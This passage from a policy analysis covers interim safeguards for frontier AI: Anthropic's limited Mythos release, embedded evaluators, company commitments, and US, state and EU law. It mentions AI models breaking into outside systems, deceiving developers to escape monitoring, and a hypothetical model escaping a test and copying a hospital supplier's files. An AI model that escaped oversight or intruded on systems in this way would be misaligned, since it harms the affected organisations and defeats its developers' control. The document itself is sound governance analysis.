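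The most important recent case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model was very good at turning software flaws into working attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic gave model access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely shared code, and then pass on what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers had models with the same skill.

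Anthropic wrote at the launch that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Its safety framework had not required it to restrict the release, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time. The July version of the framework still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The most cautious release of the year was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could have decided against the restriction without breaking its policy.

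The restriction was imperfect from the start. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through one of Anthropic's contractors. Each additional partner gives unauthorised users another way they could get in. But the partners never had the weights, so Anthropic could still close an account.

A result from July shows how a head start can help. Working with a researcher, Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it. Flaws in software already installed on millions of machines take much longer to fix.

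A head start also lasts only until a rival catches up. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier in general ability, about three months after the Mythos announcement. Nobody has shown that K3 matched Mythos at hacking, but if it had, no agreement would have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights.

All 11 named partners have their headquarters in the United States, partly because American companies make so much of the world's software. A bank in Nairobi benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it could not use Mythos to examine its own systems unless Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic was therefore deciding which countries' institutions could prepare for a new kind of attack, and most governments would want some part in that decision.

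### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, placed six of its staff at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published that month, Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station permanently in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

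OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Agreed separately for each organisation |
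| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Each publishes independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Someone who works on site can notice things that a visiting tester would miss, such as a warning that managers ignored or a test that staff quietly dropped. Evaluators with access to models in internal use can also examine them well before release. A request to delay publication could matter a great deal when leading models arrive about every three months, because a report that comes out one model late is mostly out of date.

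Evaluators are in a weaker position than the bank examiners they are compared with. An examiner works for an agency that can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice, and the bank cannot refuse the examiner entry. METR has no legal power to stop a release, and it depends on the companies for access. It does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still wants to be invited back. Even bank examiners can become too friendly with the banks they supervise. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks before the financial crisis.

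METR works in both companies, which makes them easier to compare, but much of what the public knows now depends on one small organisation. A simple law could fix the weakest point by guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to report serious dangers to a regulator. The evaluators would not need the power to block anything.

### How well companies have kept their promises

The longest record of company-run safeguards comes from the commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) committed them to internal and external testing for dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks. Where it referred to particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any released by then.

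*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders have no evidence that the company kept its promise, but it does not prove poor security, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how.

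Safety frameworks score poorly when researchers compare them with practice in other dangerous industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks would score 52%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement without new science, by adopting practices their competitors already use.

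The AI Safety Index grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, collected evidence on 35 indicators, and a panel of eight experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. The institute's own views probably influenced what it chose to measure, so the ranking is more useful than the grades themselves. The index roughly matches the other two studies in finding large differences between companies.

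All three studies rely heavily on what companies publish, and none establishes how often a framework changed a decision. Individual cases provide some evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for bypassing its own filters that performed at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. A public target can apparently lead a company to complete the work, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

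Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises, and had called the first version experimental. Whether it broke the commitments depends on whether an experimental release counts as deployment, and no authority could settle that question.

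### Whether self-policing leads to law

Critics say that companies can't police themselves while they compete for customers and investors. On the day of the White House Accord, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A safety framework is little use if the people who run it ignore its warnings. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

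The best reply is that company safeguards give lawmakers something to work from. GovAI points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Similarly, scientists' own precautions for recombinant DNA research became binding on federally funded laboratories. Companies tried out capability thresholds and risk reports before any legislature required them, and could drop the ones that failed.

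Law has also restored attention to manipulation, a risk that OpenAI dropped from its voluntary framework in 2025. In May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the new rules in California and Europe. Its risk tiers cover harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to assess. OpenAI still treats its voluntary framework as the foundation, but it can no longer choose for itself which risks to examine in Europe.

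California's fines for breaking a published framework discourage companies from breaking their promises, but they also give company lawyers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has moved from lists of required controls to "strong arguments" that a model is safe, because it found the lists too rigid as the technology changed. Unlike a list, which an inspector can check, such an argument has to be evaluated by someone who is free to reject it.

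Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise the standard of evidence, so that developers do not drift towards the weakest one. Company frameworks already supply draft thresholds, tests and safeguards for such a rule, but they leave each company to judge its own case.

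The companies that signed the voluntary White House commitments in July 2023 intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 was also voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

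## Interim safeguards set by governments

Ten days after Trump signed that order, his Commerce Secretary used an older law to cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models. Government safeguards for frontier AI are now a mix of voluntary arrangements, binding law and orders that officials improvise in an emergency. The table leaves out the improvised orders.

| Measure | What triggers it | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | In force |
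|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | None, but developers may give the government early access | None | None | Framework final since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report at release | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
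| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Much the same | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce its risks and protect its weights | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

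### The June order and its unpublished framework

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up early government access to models with one dangerous ability, hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before a limited release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run infrastructure. The public release may come weeks later.

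Officials had finished the framework for these previews by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They did not publish it, and in September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked them to. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that few open-source developers had been able to preview the framework. In mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Despite an agreement in September, the White House had by early November refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on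 AI Testing Framework*.

Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That reason does not apply to the timetable, the criteria for choosing partners or the way to contest a decision.

In June the US government limited access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter on 12 June, exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos controls on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials and, at their request, released it only to a small group. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

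*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. This is persuasive for June, since OpenAI could hardly ignore a request from a government that had just shut down a rival's products. The argument is harder to judge for later launches, because outsiders do not know which models officials previewed or what they asked for.

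The legal basis was also weak. Commerce often sends private letters restricting exports of chips to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide.

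### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it, but the state cannot delay a release. Before release, the developer publishes a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, according to Brookings. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use.

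California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public accusation of non-compliance came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. California has announced no penalty.

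The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53. Under the law, a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the break-in, and Scott Wiener, who wrote it as a state senator, thinks that was a mistake.

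New York and Illinois have copied most of California's definitions, including this one. Illinois adds the country's first compulsory audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must see unredacted material, that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a weak framework makes the audit easier to pass.

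Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer could not easily avoid them. But the fines are small for a large developer. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the compute threshold, so California did not require the release reports that Anthropic published for them.

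### What the EU requires

The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold that it considers equally risky. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

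The code of practice of July 2025 explains how to do this. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories have to send the Commission a report on each of their riskiest models by the time they release it, although a company acting in good faith can send a short version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. They also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already proven safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

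Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are much stronger than California's, but developers can still release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. By early December, the Commission had announced no fines under these powers.

Incident reporting has a gap in Europe too. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which people can use for some purpose, and not for the models inside them. The code fills this gap for its signatories, who have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that has not signed could dispute whether it had to report.

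### One model from training to release

Suppose a San Francisco developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue finishes training a model called Heron on 1 October 2026. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company has signed the European code. It plans to let a few American infrastructure companies use Heron first, then sell it to everyone, including customers in the EU.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Whom the developer must tell | Who may test Heron | Who can legally stop it |
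|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Training ends | Nobody new, since it notified the European Commission months ago | Anyone the developer invites | Nobody has a clear power |
| 12 October | Staff start using it | California, in a later confidential summary | Anyone the developer invites | Nobody has a clear power |
| 2 November | Federal preview starts | Nobody, because the preview is voluntary | Federal officials, by agreement | Nobody has a clear power |
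| 2 December | Trusted partners get access | The public, through California's release report | The partners, on the developer's terms | Commerce, if courts accept its June reasoning |
| 16 December | Public release | The Commission, through the model report | The Commission, and any customer within the terms of use | The Commission within the EU, and perhaps Commerce |

The public report is due on 2 December, two weeks before the launch, because SB 53 treats giving a model to outsiders for their own use as deployment. The Commission might not get the full model report until January. If the developer delayed Heron's release until the new year, New York's law would also apply.

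Commerce might be able to interfere earlier than the table indicates. Its June letter covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States, so a similar letter in October could bar Heron's own foreign engineers from using it, though American staff could continue.

Suppose that on 20 October Heron escapes from a test and copies files from a hospital supplier's server, but nobody is hurt. California would require a report only if Heron had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The federal framework is voluntary, and the laws in New York and Illinois are not yet in force. In Europe, the company could argue that the Act exempts research on a model not yet on the market. If Heron did the same to a server in Lyon in January, the company would have five days to tell the Commission.

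### Safeguards that governments could add quickly

| Measure | Risk it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting | Other developers repeating the same accident | Staff time, and leaks about flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies hiding known dangers | Some mistaken reports and exposure of secrets |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Carelessness, and victims going unpaid | Premiums, which could be high |
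| Security rules for weights | Theft by criminals or foreign states | Slower research and expensive equipment |
| Duties before wide internal use | Escape or sabotage before release | Short delays, and sensitive knowledge in government hands |
| Temporary halt | Dangerous abilities arriving before safeguards | Lost benefits, and a chance for rivals to catch up |

#### Reporting and whistleblowers

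A legislature could close the reporting gap by counting it as an incident whenever an AI system escapes a test or breaks into an outside system, even if nobody is injured. Aviation has a precedent for handling less serious events. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA generally won't penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI developers could get similar protection for near misses but not for serious incidents. Officials would then have more reports to sort, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

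A shorter deadline would help less than it seems to, because California's 15 days start only when an incident is discovered (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company that doesn't look for accidents will find few to report, so developers should also have to keep logs of what their models do on outside systems and check those logs regularly.

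Employees may know about a danger that the logs don't show or that managers would rather not report. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing this protection. An engineer on another team who read an alarming message about Heron might have none. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates but limits protection from retaliation in the same way, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors and job applicants. Extending the American laws to everyone who works on a model would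 cost very little.

#### Insurance

Insurance will take longer. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislature dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after industry lobbying. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A law requiring unlimited cover might therefore forbid frontier AI in practice.

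The American nuclear industry solved a similar problem by sharing the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, which brings the total to about $16 billion. If the five leading American AI developers each had to pledge $20 billion in the same way, victims could claim up to $100 billion, and each developer would have a strong reason to want the other four inspected. But the Act also limits the industry's liability, so victims or taxpayers could bear the remaining costs of a larger disaster.

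#### Security and internal use

A security rule could require developers to encrypt model weights, limit who can copy them and pay outsiders to try to steal them. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of protection and judged that the highest, meant to stop the most capable states, was not yet possible. A law could require a lower level now and raise it later. Such a rule protects the public only while the weights are secret, so it does not help with models whose weights developers publish.

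The least burdensome rule for internal use would require a company to notify a regulator before most of its staff get access to a model, and to include the test results and a description of how it monitors the model. For Heron, that would mean notifying the regulator by 12 October. Illinois will require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but leading models now arrive every three months, so a summary could reach officials after the model had been replaced.

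#### A temporary halt

The strongest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

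A halt is the only measure on the list that would give everyone time to build the others. But an American ban would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and developers could make up some of the lost time when it ended. If researchers kept improving their methods at the sixfold yearly rate, those methods would be about 2.4 times as efficient after a six-month halt on large training runs. Models could then improve in one jump, which would be harder to test than several small steps. Casar's narrower version would limit that jump if it also stopped AI from doing the research in the meantime, but it would require inspections inside the companies.

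### Stopgaps that last, clash or replace a treaty

Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years. It has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently until 2065, because reactor owners and investors came to depend on it. A weak AI rule could persist for a similar reason. Once companies have hired staff and auditors to comply with SB 53, they may defend it against stricter rules.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but it can end a law that nobody wanted to end. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over spending. Congress revived it in November. Expiry dates therefore suit measures that become more harmful the longer they last, such as a halt or an emergency order against one model. For incident reporting, a compulsory review is safer, since nobody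 benefits if developers suddenly stop reporting. California's law already requires such a review. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold.

Some conflicts between the rules are minor. A company with reporting deadlines of 72 hours, five days and 15 days can meet them all by reporting to everyone within 72 hours. A conflict over access would be more serious. If the unpublished American framework forbids developers to share a model with foreign governments, a developer could not obey it and also let the European Commission test the model. Publishing the framework would at least show whether it contains such a ban.

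The federal government has also opposed state regulation, and a draft bill in June proposed to override certain state AI laws temporarily, according to Pillsbury. A federal law with equally strong duties would be simpler for companies and protect people in all 50 states. But if Congress overrode the state laws and then failed to agree on a replacement, it would remove the only binding American rules written for frontier models.

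Illinois has a better way to make room for a national rule: it lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's if the state finds the federal standard substantially equivalent and it requires audits at least as rigorous. California and New York have similar clauses without the condition on audits. A legislature could add a few words to accept an equivalent international standard on the same terms. The state rule would then stay in force until a treaty took effect.

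Interim rules could also weaken the demand for a treaty, because governments can cite them as proof that they have acted. This is most likely with voluntary measures, which cost companies little. Binding rules may instead strengthen that demand, as they did with DuPont and the American banks, because a developer that has to pay for audits in Illinois has a reason to want its competitors in Beijing to pay for them too.

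National rules will be easier to merge if they share requirements and definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement among states and other countries on published safety frameworks, and the three American states already share a definition of catastrophic risk. Europe and the states still differ on which models and incidents their rules cover. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, so the two sides could move closer if California adopted its agency's recommendations.

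A common incident form would be easier still. California's form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use, according to the law on CounselStack. Other governments could adopt those four items without agreeing on penalties or thresholds, and American and Chinese officials could use the same form for the incident channel they announced in September.
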